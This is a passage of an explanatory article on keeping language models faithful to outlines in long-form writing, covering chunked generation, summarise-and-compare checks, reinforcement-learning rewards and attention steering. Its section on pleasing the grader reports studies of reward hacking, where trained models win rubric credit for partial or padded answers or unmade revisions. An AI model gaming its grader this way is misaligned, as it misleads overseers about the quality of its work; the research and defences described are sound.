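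DOC, the successor to Re3, split each outline point into smaller events and then split those again. It wrote a passage for each of the smallest events and moved on when automatic scores indicated that the passage had covered its event. Readers compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words on the same top-level point and found 65.3% of DOC's faithful to it, against 37.1% of Re3's. When Yang and colleagues checked individual events, they found the planned event in the right passage or a neighbouring one only 58.5% of the time. Without the auxiliary model that steered each passage towards its event, the figure was 37.8%.

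The writing model was OPT-175B, from 2022, and a current model would surely do better. Still, giving a model only one event to write doesn't guarantee that the event will happen in the text.

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about models that stop writing too early. The researchers trained the same model on three sets of examples whose longest answers had 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, and its longest answers were roughly 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. Writing in parts gets around this limit because each part is a length the model was trained to write.

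AgentWrite, a pipeline by Bai and colleagues, first has the model turn a request into a plan that gives each paragraph a main point and a target length of 200 to 1,000 words. The model then writes one paragraph at a time. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, this raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100. A 2,000-word text would score 25 on a request for 5,000 words. The quality score, graded by GPT-4o itself, rose from 85.3 to 87.5. Bai and colleagues didn't measure whether the paragraphs kept to their main points.

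The systems differ in what the model can see while it writes a part:

| System | Plan | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| OC, fine-tuned | Current point only | All of it |
| OC, prompted | Whole outline, then the current point | All of it |
| Re3 | Points so far, including the current one | A summary and the last passage |
| DOC | Current and next events | Summaries and the last passage |
| AgentWrite | Whole plan, then the current point | All of it |

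Bai and colleagues also used AgentWrite to produce 6,000 long training examples, and smaller models trained on them learned to write more than 10,000 words in a single output. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trains a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs, and prompts it to plan in detail before writing one long answer. Such training removes the need for separate requests, but the whole plan is then in the context throughout, and only the model's training can prevent front-loading.

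### Comparisons with writing in one pass

*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the two approaches on research papers averaging about 4,750 words. Qwen2.5-72B summarised each section of a paper in four or five sentences, and these summaries served as the plan. Nine models, including Qwen2.5-72B, then wrote the paper from the plan, either in one pass or section by section with their earlier sections in the context. Qwen2.5-72B also graded the results, so the scores may favour its own papers. Some of the scores, out of 100, are below, with one pass before the arrow and section by section after it. A higher repetition score means less repetition.

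| Model | Following the plan | Length | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 → 87 | 21 → 93 | 82 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 → 85 | 15 → 93 | 85 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 → 88 | 58 → 98 | 40 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 → 86 | 55 → 97 | 50 → 60 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 75 → 81 | 18 → 75 | 75 → 62 |

Length improved greatly, but the score for following the plan rose by only 0 to 6 points across the nine models. To check the grader, Wu and colleagues replaced a tenth of the sections in Qwen2.5-72B's papers with sections from other texts, and the score fell from 88 to 85. It fell to 80 with a fifth of the sections replaced and to 52 with nine tenths replaced. Because the score falls so little for each section replaced, a gain of 5 points may correspond to correcting roughly one section in eight.

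They also conclude that writing in one pass leads to more repetition, but five of the nine models scored better on repetition when they wrote that way. This is probably in large part because those five wrote only about 13% to 21% of the required length in one pass, and a short text has less room for repetition. The two models that wrote more than half the required length in one pass, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, had the worst repetition scores of all, and both improved when they wrote section by section.

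A more recent comparison gives less support to elaborate pipelines. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, ran seven methods on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four work from outlines (CogWriter, Dome, StoryWriter and SuperWriter), and three are baselines: a single plain request, a single request to think step by step, and a draft with two rounds of self-revision.

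SuperWriter scored highest on one set of quality criteria, with 6.50 out of 10 compared with 6.07 for the plain request. On another set, the plain request scored highest, with 6.70 compared with 6.61 for SuperWriter. The other outline methods scored below the plain request on both sets, even though StoryWriter uses three to five calls for its outline. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 2 points, so the ranking could easily change with other texts.

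Song also examined whether better outlines led to better writing. Comparable scores for outlines and writing were moderately correlated (0.43 to 0.58), but with only seven methods to rank, correlations of that size often arise by chance.

The test covered six source texts, and the same model wrote and graded everything. The methods also had the unusual task of extracting an outline from an existing text and then expanding it again. Several methods ran without important components, such as SuperWriter's refinement stage and StoryWriter's writing agent, and Re3 and DOC weren't included. None of the writing scores measured whether each planned event appeared where the plan put it. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that an outline pipeline improves a 2026 model's prose, but it doesn't show whether writing in parts makes the model follow a given plan more closely.

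### Calls and seams

A model that writes in parts has to reread its earlier text before each new part. If AgentWrite produces twenty parts of 500 tokens, the model writes 10,000 tokens but rereads 95,000 tokens of its own earlier text over the twenty calls, and it reads the plan twenty times. Software can reduce this repeated processing by reusing stored computations when the beginning of a prompt hasn't changed. The polishing step in prompted OC also adds to what the model has to write, roughly doubling the number of tokens.

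Requesting all the parts at once would avoid the rereading and save time, but the model would write each part without seeing the others. When Bai and colleagues tried this, the quality score on the longest requests fell from 87.5 to 80.9, with coherence falling most.

Parts written in order can still fit together poorly. AgentWrite's outputs sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or kept stopping to summarise, and they scored about 2% lower on coherence and clarity than GPT-4o's ordinary outputs. A likely reason is that a model asked for one paragraph tends to give it an ending.

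*Nomad* (2026), a system that explores a subject and writes reports on it, tries to prevent reports that wander even though each section makes sense on its own. Each section of the outline includes a sentence on how the section advances the report and connects to its neighbours, and the model receives this sentence as an instruction when it writes the section.

### Points that need preparation

In the story of Vivek, a fine-tuned OC model writes the first passage from a plan point about Vivek finding a portrait of his father. Nothing in that point suggests he has a wife, so the model may not mention one, and might even write that he lives alone. In the third plan point, his wife Padma smashes the portrait because she suspects an affair. By then, the model has already finished the passages in which she could have noticed his absences. Showing the model the whole plan would solve this, but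 Yang and colleagues found that the model can then write later events too soon.

One answer is to track a setup and its payoff separately. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each piece of foreshadowing by its setup, its payoff and a trigger, the condition that has to hold before the payoff makes sense. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the setup is that one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel. The payoff, that someone stole it to give the hound his scent, has to wait until the reader has learned about the hound. Before each new scene, the system checks which triggers the story has met and adds only the corresponding payoffs to the prompt. Afterwards it removes the payoffs that the scene delivered and records any new setups.

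Yun and colleagues tested this on summaries of books. In one experiment, they cut each summary off just before a payoff and had models continue it. With the system, GPT-4.1-mini's continuations scored 0.91 out of 1 for matching the original payoff, compared with 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. This gap is unsurprising because the system had just put the payoff in the prompt. Recognising the right moment for a payoff was harder. When the text was revealed bit by bit, GPT-4.1-mini detected 69.8% of payoffs with the system and 58.0% with a prompt that drew attention to the foreshadowing. Three smaller models detected less than 30% with either method.

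If the plan is written in advance, the author can avoid most of the timing problem by including the preparation in it. The first point for Vivek might then read "Vivek finds the portrait, and Padma notices that he comes home late." The model can write this without being given the third point.

### Errors in the plan

A model that writes each part from its plan point will also reproduce the plan's mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that occasional errors in DOC's detailed outlines were especially damaging because the drafting stage built on them. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) makes the same criticism of outline-based writing in general, and adds that a rigid outline makes it hard to revise a story without rewriting much of what came before.

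The problem is greatest when a model also writes the plan. In Zierstek and colleagues' book model, for instance, a fault in the first chapter can reach later chapters through both the earlier text and those chapters' plans.

*GEIS* (2026), a system for writing long articles, audits the finished draft and revises weak sections because a one-way pipeline passes flaws from each stage to the next. Auditing the plan would take less work, since a plan is much shorter than the text. DOC made this easy for people. In a test, human authors each had fifteen minutes to edit the plan. In 80% of responses they said DOC gave them more control than Re3, and in 5% they said Re3 gave them more.

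It also helps if the writing stage can reject a plan point. In one of Nomad's reports, the outline called for a chart, but its research record didn't contain enough explicit values to plot, so Nomad dropped the section instead of inventing numbers. However, a program that only counts plan points would record this as an omission.

### When to write in parts

Writing in parts makes the most sense when a person supplies the plan, the points have a definite order, and each point can fill a passage, as in a technical manual or a report with required sections. It also makes sense when the model stops early. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 959 words in one pass for a 100-section story, and rewording the plan is unlikely to make it write a hundred full sections. Length alone is a weaker reason with recent models, some of which can write 9,000 words in one pass.

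For a text of a few hundred words, one request to a current model will often be enough, and a quick check will show whether the plan points are bunched at the start. Writing in parts also works badly for some plans. If an essay has to return to the same three themes throughout, giving each theme its own passage would spread the plan points evenly but confine each theme to one part of the essay. Instructions that apply to the whole text, such as keeping to the past tense, have to go into every request.

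For a long text, a reasonable default is to include the whole plan in each request, mark which points are finished and which must wait, and put the current point at the end, next to the most recently written passage. The request should also include a length for the part and an instruction not to add a conclusion. If the complete text no longer fits in the context, a summary can replace the older passages, as in Re3. Rewriting only the sentences on either side of a join is a safer way to smooth it than a full rewrite, which can move the plan points again.

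## Checking the text against the plan

A developer can let a model write without limiting what it sees, then compare the result with the plan. Li and colleagues do this in their second method, *dual-task learning* (Dual), which treats summarising as the reverse of writing from an outline. If a text follows its outline, a summary of the text should reproduce the outline. The idea comes from machine translation. As *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) explains, developers trained two translation models together and penalised them when a sentence translated into another language and back differed from the original.

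### The penalty used in training

There are two ways to work out the probability of an outline o and a text y occurring together. One can start with the outline and write the text from it, or start with the text and summarise it. Both have to give the same number:

P(o) × P(y | o) = P(o, y) = P(y) × P(o | y)

In practice, a writing model estimates P(y | o) and a summarising model estimates P(o | y), and nothing makes the two estimates agree. Taking logarithms and subtracting one side from the other gives a quantity that should be zero. Li and colleagues square it and add it to the usual training loss:

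L = [log P̂(o) + log P(y | o) − log P̂(y) − log P(o | y)]²

P̂(o) and P̂(y) estimate how likely the outline and the text are on their own. Squaring penalizes errors in either direction.

The penalty is the squared gap between two differences. The first, log P(y | o) − log P̂(y), measures how much the outline helps predict the text. The second, log P(o | y) − log P̂(o), measures how much the text helps predict the outline. Suppose the second is 40 because the summariser can easily guess the outline from the text, but the first is only 15 because the writer hardly uses the outline. The penalty is then 25², or 625. Training can lower it by making the writer rely more on the outline, which is the aim. It could also do so by making the summariser worse, though an ordinary training loss on the summariser would discourage that.

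The penalty doesn't take position in the text into account, so it doesn't directly discourage front-loading. It may still spread the plan out a little, because the outline of a human-written training text helps predict late sentences as well as early ones.

### Draft, summarise, compare, rewrite

For ChatGPT and Vicuna, Li and colleagues turn the same idea into four requests:

1. Write a draft from the opening sentence and the outline.
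2. Summarise the draft into a stated number of one-sentence points.
3. Compare this summary with the true outline and consider how to improve the text.
4. Write the text again from the opening and the outline, using what the comparison revealed.

Here is an invented example with a five-point outline:

1. A burst pipe floods the town library.
2. Volunteers carry the books to a school gym.
3. The insurer refuses to pay because the library has no inspection certificate.
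4. A retired plumber finds the certificate.
5. The insurer pays, and the library reopens in spring.

The draft describes the flood, spends several paragraphs on volunteers drying pages, and ends with "The insurer paid within a week, and the library reopened in spring." Its summary has three points: a pipe floods the library, volunteers rescue the books, and the library reopens after an insurance payment. Points 3 and 4 of the plan are missing.

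The repair needs a new passage between the gym and the reopening, in which the insurer refuses to pay and the plumber finds the certificate. The ending also has to change, because an insurer that first refused wouldn't have paid within a week. A new summary of the text should then include all five points in order.

A summary can omit something the draft mentions only briefly, so it is worth searching the draft for the refusal before adding it. The summariser should also be free to choose the number of points. If it has to produce five, it may split the volunteers' work into three points to reach that number, which would hide the gap.

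The last step of Li and colleagues' method rewrites the whole text instead of repairing individual passages, so it can bring back front-loading, as the polishing step in prompted outline control can.

### What dual-task learning achieved

Each cell below gives the score without any control, then with Dual, then with Dual and outline control (OC) together.

| Model and dataset | DV | PD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
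| BART-base, news (CDM) | 2.21 / 2.43 / 2.66 | 1.09 / 2.37 / 2.93 | 14.74 / 15.20 / 17.39 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, news (CDM) | 2.63 / 2.49 / 2.85 | 3.44 / 3.62 / 4.76 | 18.96 / 18.54 / 19.40 |
| BART-base, fiction (WPOG) | 1.97 / 2.61 / 2.49 | 1.42 / 2.85 / 3.29 | 10.94 / 15.97 / 17.68 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, fiction (WPOG) | 2.37 / 2.71 / 2.85 | 2.01 / 3.85 / 4.76 | 16.93 / 19.07 / 19.40 |

Dual clearly helped with fiction, where Consistency Degree (CD) rose by about 5 points for BART and 2 for ChatGPT. On news, ChatGPT's CD and Distribution Variation (DV) both fell slightly, although Li and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial on both datasets. The fall in CD is surprising because Dual revises the text after comparing a ChatGPT summary with the plan, and CD is based on the same comparison. The drops are small, and Li and colleagues report averages of three runs without their spread, so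 Dual probably made little difference to ChatGPT's use of the plan on news.

Dual increased overlap with the human-written texts more than OC did. The share of their words that also appeared in ChatGPT's versions rose by 1.3 percentage points on news and 1.1 on fiction with Dual, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 with OC. Li and colleagues suggest that a strong model gains more from revising its work than from instructions to write it segment by segment. But for ChatGPT, OC beat Dual on all three measures of outline use on both datasets, and those measures probably matter more if the main problem is front-loading.

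BART scored lower on all three outline measures when trained with both methods than with OC alone. On news, its Peak-value Distance (PD) was 2.93 with both and 4.06 with OC alone. Li and colleagues think the methods conflict. Under OC, the writer works on one plan point at a time, so the summariser also has to recover one point from one snippet, instead of summarising the whole text and thereby checking it against the whole plan.

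With ChatGPT, the combination gave the highest PD on both datasets, but its CD was lower than that of OC alone. Its PD (4.76) and CD (19.40) are identical for news and fiction, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The student raters scored the combined versions higher for completeness and relevance, by 0.5 points for BART and 0.18 for ChatGPT. The combination takes nine requests for a three-point plan.

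Li and colleagues also tried putting an example outline and its story in ChatGPT's prompt. This barely changed the word overlap on fiction (from 46.36 to 46.53, compared with 47.42 with Dual). They suspect the randomly chosen examples confused the model with a different style. They don't report DV, PD or CD for this test, so an example might still affect how evenly a model uses its plan.

### Rewards for keeping to a plan

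More recent work uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow instructions, with a grader scoring each output. This should also reduce exposure bias, because the model practises continuing from its own text. Exposure bias may be one reason the Pageshift model drifted after training on books that matched their plans.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. The model writes two responses to each instruction, and a larger model grades both on every question, with help from small programs for exact requirements such as keywords. The model then learns to prefer the response with the higher weighted score. Drawing on 130,000 checklists, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions. Training with the same grader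 but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1, so the gain came from the checklist and not just from the larger model. Training with a conventional reward model, which gives each response one overall score, raised the result to 83.5 but made the model worse at following formatting rules.

A single score for a long document can also reward a section that departs from the plan, because the other sections raise the score. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each segment separately. The model writes eight versions of a segment from the same preceding text. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates them on adherence to the section title and outline, coherence with the earlier text, and relevance to the request. Training then favours the versions that score above the average of the eight.

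With these rewards, Qwen3-32B scored 38.84 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 35.85 before training and 36.03 after training with one reward per document. Without the adherence rating, it scored only 36.36, but removing either of the other two ratings lowered the score more. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well each section matched its outline. The same Gemini model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, but a grader from another model family ranked the methods in the same order, and human raters preferred the segment-trained model.

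Wan and Chen apply a similar scheme to whole chapters. Each training example starts from a saved story of up to nine chapters, which the model wrote before this training, and the model then writes the next chapter. It therefore practises writing late chapters as well as openings, and it continues from the kind of text it produces itself. They report that this gives a usable training signal even for a model with 4 billion parameters.

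Another design choice is how much one missing point should cost. With a plain average, a report that fully covers four of five sections scores 0.8. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) combines the section scores r₁ to rₙ in a way that punishes a neglected section more heavily:

R = n / Σ (1 / (1 + rᵢ)) − 1

The same report now scores 0.67. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) gives no credit for optional points until the text covers every required one, so a model can't make up for an omission with extras.

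The grader may also need training to detect omissions. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a low-effort way to make training examples. A model answers a request once with all its requirements and once with some removed, and the grader learns to prefer the first answer for the full request. For outlines, one could delete a point from the plan to produce the second answer.

The reward can also depend on where each sentence appears. *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) uses a classifier that predicts which part of a paper's introduction each sentence belongs to. A sentence about results in the background part would lower the score, even if the introduction needs that sentence elsewhere.

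If a plan consists of actions, a program can check whether the model followed it, without a grader. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote formal rules for which tools an agent has to call, how often and in what order. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the agent satisfies. In tests, seven untrained models broke rules about overall order more often than any other type. Elkoussy and Perez then trained Qwen3-4B, basing half of the reward on compliance and the rest on the answer and similarity to a reference run.

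Compliance on 360 tasks rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. On procedures that Elkoussy and Perez left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, which suggests that the model learned something general about following a procedure. However, the model is small, the tools only did arithmetic, and one procedure with nested loops stayed at 0%.

This kind of generalisation matters because a user's plan may differ from anything in training. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that models without a plan fell back on often incomplete workflows from their training. They call for training models to follow the plan they receive. Such a model would depend more on good plans, though, because in these runs a poor plan hurt performance more than having none.

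### Pleasing the grader

A model can also learn to get high scores from a grader without doing what the grader is supposed to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias component, for instance by making responses longer when the grader gives longer responses higher scores.

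In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a grader checking the responses against lists of criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and asked three stronger models whether the responses met them. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

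In about 36% of these false credits, the response met only some parts of a criterion. One of Vivek's plan points has two parts: he hides the portrait under a loose brick, and he often leaves work to look at it. A grader might give credit for text that mentions only the hiding place. In other cases, the grader inferred something the response never stated, or accepted a passage that was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

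A more accurate grader doesn't solve the problem if the criteria are incomplete. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised padding or mistakes.

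A reward for covering plan points would have the same imbalance, and a front-loaded text would get the full reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports a similar problem in early runs of its checklist training, where models sometimes produced an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The remedy was an extra item on every checklist to check whether the response addressed the request directly and without unnecessary material.

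None of these studies measures how often a model trained on outlines deceives a grader that checks plan-following, so the percentages from medicine and science are only a warning. There are some partial defences:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same weaknesses every time. With a stronger judge, this improved scores by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another.
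- *Plan Before Search* (2026) rewards a search agent when the wording of its reasoning matches its plan, but gives the full reward above a set level of overlap. The agent gains nothing more by copying the plan word for word.
- For long texts, the reward could depend on where the text develops each point, with the opening earning credit only for the points that belong there.

### Revision loops

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the models it tested, which reason before answering, rarely checked their own drafts. When writing, they mostly set subgoals and seldom went back to see whether they had met them, although in maths they verified answers and abandoned bad approaches. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 20.9% to 67.3%, but its score on a writing benchmark only from 71.2 to 71.8.

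Liu and colleagues built training examples in which one model drafts a text, another criticises it, and the first restates the criticism as its own reasoning before revising. They kept only the revisions that raised the score. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a revision earned credit only if the model identified a real problem, proposed a suitable change, and made that change in the final text. Without the last condition, a model could earn credit for changes it proposed but never made.

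After this training, Qwen3-8B's research reports covered 72.5% of the expected key points, up from 63.8%. Training on the finished texts alone, without the drafts and criticism, gave 65.7%. Only 24% of the useful revisions in research reports, and 10.5% in the writing benchmark, corrected a failure to meet the user's requirements. Many of the others improved general quality, so the higher scores don't directly measure plan adherence.

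Revising the text to fix one plan point can also make it stop following others. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* found that research agents were unreliable at revising reports over several rounds of feedback, so after each change it is worth rechecking the plan points the text already covered as well as the one being fixed.

The order of repairs also matters, because polishing dialogue is of little use when the scene may have to move. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) fixes a script's storyline first, then locks it and works on details. A round counts as an improvement only if it raises the overall score by at least 1 point, which keeps the system from rewriting a script over small fluctuations in the score.

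### Checking afterwards or steering beforehand

Checking afterwards works best when a draft has a few isolated faults. If a model has a 5% chance of missing each of twenty plan points, independently of the others, about 64% of drafts will miss at least one. A full rewrite has the same 64% risk. Rewriting only the passages that should cover the missed points, with the same 5% failure rate, leaves at least one gap in about 5% of texts. The 5% figure assumes a perfect grader. If the grader detects only 80% of the gaps, about 21% of texts still have at least one, so improving the grader may help more than adding another round.

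A later check also suits stories in which early scenes set up later ones. The model can write with the whole plan in view, and the grader can judge whether the setup worked once both scenes are written. The grader can also find contradictions between parts that each follow their own plan point.

Front-loading is harder to repair because the material is all there but in the wrong place. Correcting BART's cookie article would mean rewriting nearly all of it, so it is better to supply the points one at a time. Steering is also safer for long texts in which a missed event affects everything after it. For example, if chapter 3 omits a death, the character may appear in ten more chapters before anyone checks.

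Checking each part before starting the next is a reasonable compromise for long texts. For agents it may be essential, since a later revision can't always reverse an action. Elkoussy and Perez tested this by checking each tool call before it ran. Compliance rose in five of seven models when the check blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let it insist on the call. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations worked worst for four of the seven, because it gave them no chance to recover.

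## Raising the plan's weight during generation

A developer who runs a model directly can also change its calculations as it writes, so that the plan has more influence on each token. The software can adjust the output logits before it picks the next token, or it can raise the attention logits for plan tokens inside the network to give those tokens more weight. Neither approach changes the model's training or the wording of the prompt.

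### Comparing runs with and without the plan

One can measure a plan's effect on the next token by running the model twice on the same text, once with the plan visible and once with it hidden, and comparing the logits. The plan raises the logits of some tokens relative to the run where it is hidden. Tian and Zhang (2025) amplify this difference with Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA), the method they introduce in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*. They designed SPA for writing code, where the guidance describes what the program should do, but the same calculation applies to an outline.

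Tian and Zhang treat the logits as a function F(w), where w sets how strongly the chosen text counts. F(0) gives the logits with the text hidden, and F(1) gives the model's ordinary logits. They want F(w) for a w above 1, which no ordinary run of the model provides. They approximate it with the first two terms of a Taylor expansion, which estimates a curve from its value and slope at one point:

F(w) ≈ F(0) + w × F′(0)

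The slope is unknown too, so they estimate it from the two runs as F(1) − F(0). Writing f(with) for F(1) and f(without) for F(0), this becomes

F(w) ≈ w × f(with) + (1 − w) × f(without)

The formula draws a straight line through the two known values and extends it past w = 1. The network's true response surely curves, but Tian and Zhang choose w by trial and error, so the mismatch mostly changes which w works best.

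They hide the text by replacing the embedding of each of its tokens with that of a placeholder token that means almost nothing. Deleting the text would shift the position of everything after it, which could change the logits for reasons unrelated to the text's content.

Here are three candidate tokens with invented logits:

| Token | With the plan | Without the plan | w = 1.5 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
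| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.75 | 5.5 |

In an ordinary run, B has the highest score. The plan doesn't affect B's score, which stays at 2.2 for every w. The plan raises A's score, so A overtakes B once w exceeds 1.2. At w = 1.5, for example, A's score is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5.

A strong boost can select tokens that suit the plan but make no sense in the sentence. Token C, for example, has a low probability with the plan and a much lower one without it, and at w = 3 this large difference gives C the highest score.

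### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators already used the same formula, under the name *classifier-free guidance*. The generator makes one prediction with the user's description and one without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the image matches the description more closely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied this to language models and found that it made them follow the prompt more closely without further training. It also made their token choices less varied.

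The text version usually works with the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits. Within any one run, the two differ by the same constant for every token, and the softmax function cancels that constant, so the result is identical. The main difference is that SPA's second run hides only the chosen part of the prompt, while guidance typically removes the whole prompt or replaces it with a *negative prompt* that describes what the user doesn't want.

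*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) guards against tokens like C by ruling out any token whose ordinary probability falls below a threshold. Tian and Zhang had a similar problem with beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel. SPA amplified noise among the low-ranked tokens, so they used the boosted logits to propose tokens and the original probabilities to rank the candidate texts.

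Guidance is standard in image generation, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few developers use it when running language models. One reason is probably the extra computation, since guidance runs the model twice for every token.

### Gains on code, and how much to trust them

Tian and Zhang tested SPA with six open models on six sets of programming tasks. The largest gain was 12.9 percentage points, for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks in which a program counts as correct if it passes all its tests.

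To save time, they switched SPA on only when the model's first program failed a test. This makes the gain look larger than the boost alone would produce, because a program that already passed can't get worse. They also report results with SPA switched on for every task:

| Model | No boost | Boost on every task | Boost only after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono 350M | 15.3% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
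| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6% | 83.2% | 88.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.6% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 67.7% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 81.7% | 84.7% | 86.2% |

The average gain is 4.7 points when the boost is always on and 7.4 points when a failed test triggers it. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the gains are 7.6 and 12.9 points, respectively. The always-on figures are the better guide for outlines, because a writer rarely has an automatic test that detects when the model has ignored a plan point.

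A second attempt also helps by itself. Without SPA, CodeLlama solved 33.6% of the tasks when it could submit one program for each and 58.0% when it could submit ten. But SPA still helped all six models when it was always on, so second attempts don't explain the whole effect.

Tian and Zhang tuned w on a fifth of the tasks and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. The best values for HumanEval ranged from 1.05 to 1.60 depending on the model, and performance fell when w was too high. They recommend 1.25 as a value that works fairly generally, but when they used the w tuned for one model with the others, the average gain disappeared (−0.3 points on HumanEval and +0.4 on another set, MBPP).

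### Was dilution the problem?

Tian and Zhang attribute the gains to reversing dilution. In five models, the share of last-layer attention on the prompt fell as the program grew. Failed programs were also longer than passing ones, by about 40% for easy and medium tasks and by 96% for hard ones. Long programs may make a model lose track of the task, but a model may also write more when it can't solve the task.

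They also grouped the HumanEval tasks by prompt length. SPA raised the share solved by 1.1 percentage points for short prompts, 3.2 for medium ones and 11.7 for long ones. They interpret this to mean that SPA helps most where dilution is worst. But a longer prompt takes up more of the context, so the generated text should dilute it less. Long prompts may instead contain more details for a model to overlook. They also left more room for improvement, since without SPA the models solved only 30.8% of the tasks with long prompts, compared with 74.3% of those with short ones.

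In one example from the SPA paper, CodeLlama was asked to count uppercase vowels but ignored the condition that they had to be uppercase. With SPA, its program listed the uppercase vowels in the first line and used the list later. SPA might also recover a plan point that a model overlooks for the same reason.

SPA helped less outside programming. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 3.1 points, and its accuracy on school maths problems by 1.1 points. It made no difference on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is too short for the prompt to lose much influence.

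None of these tasks involves thousands of words of output, where SPA could become less effective. SPA multiplies the difference the plan makes to the logits, so the same w adds less as that difference shrinks. Suppose the plan raises a token's logit by 1.0 after 100 tokens, and this effect shrinks at the rate Xiang measured for hidden states, with an exponent of 0.6. The effect would be about 0.25 after 1,000 tokens and 0.06 after 10,000. Restoring it to 1.0 at 10,000 tokens would take a w of about 16, which would also magnify a lot of noise. A real plan's effect may fade more slowly because the plan remains relevant to the text, but a w that works for a short program may still be too weak for a book.

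### Adding weight to attention

Attention boosts act earlier in the computation, before the plan's information has faded from the hidden states. They usually add a number to the attention logits of the plan's tokens. Adding 2.3, for instance, makes each plan token's weight about ten times as large relative to non-plan tokens.

PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering), an early method from 2023, instead reduces the weight of everything outside the chosen text, and only in selected attention heads. Finding the right heads takes about 1,000 training examples for each kind of task, according to Tian and Zhang. In their comparison, PASTA raised the share of programming tasks solved by 1.2 percentage points, against 7.7 for SPA, and took 48.8 seconds per task against 9.8, including a share of each method's preparation time. The comparison somewhat favors SPA, which again switched on only after a failure.

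Later methods avoid the search for heads. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* describes two of them, its own InstaBoost and an earlier method called SpotLight. InstaBoost adds the same fixed amount to the instruction's attention logits in every head. SpotLight sets a minimum share of attention for the instruction and adds only enough to reach it. If a plan receives 2% of a head's attention and the minimum is 10%, SpotLight makes the plan's weights about 5.4 times as large relative to the rest. If the plan receives 12%, SpotLight adds nothing.

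A minimum share is appealing for long texts because the boost would stay small at the start, when the plan makes up most of the context, and grow as the text dilutes the plan. It could therefore support later plan points without pushing the model as hard towards the plan in the opening sentences, where front-loading occurs.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) adjusts the strength of its boost mainly by changing how many layers it steers, rather than how much it adds in each.

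### Xiang's growing boost

The boost that Xiang used to cancel dilution also comes in milder versions, with a strength s:

s × log((q + 1) / P)

Here q + 1 is the number of tokens in the context so far, and P is the number in the prompt. At s = 0.5 the boost multiplies the prompt's weights by the square root of the factor it applies at s = 1. With a 165-token plan and uniform attention, the plan's share would be:

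| Tokens generated | No boost | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 30% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 11% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 50% |

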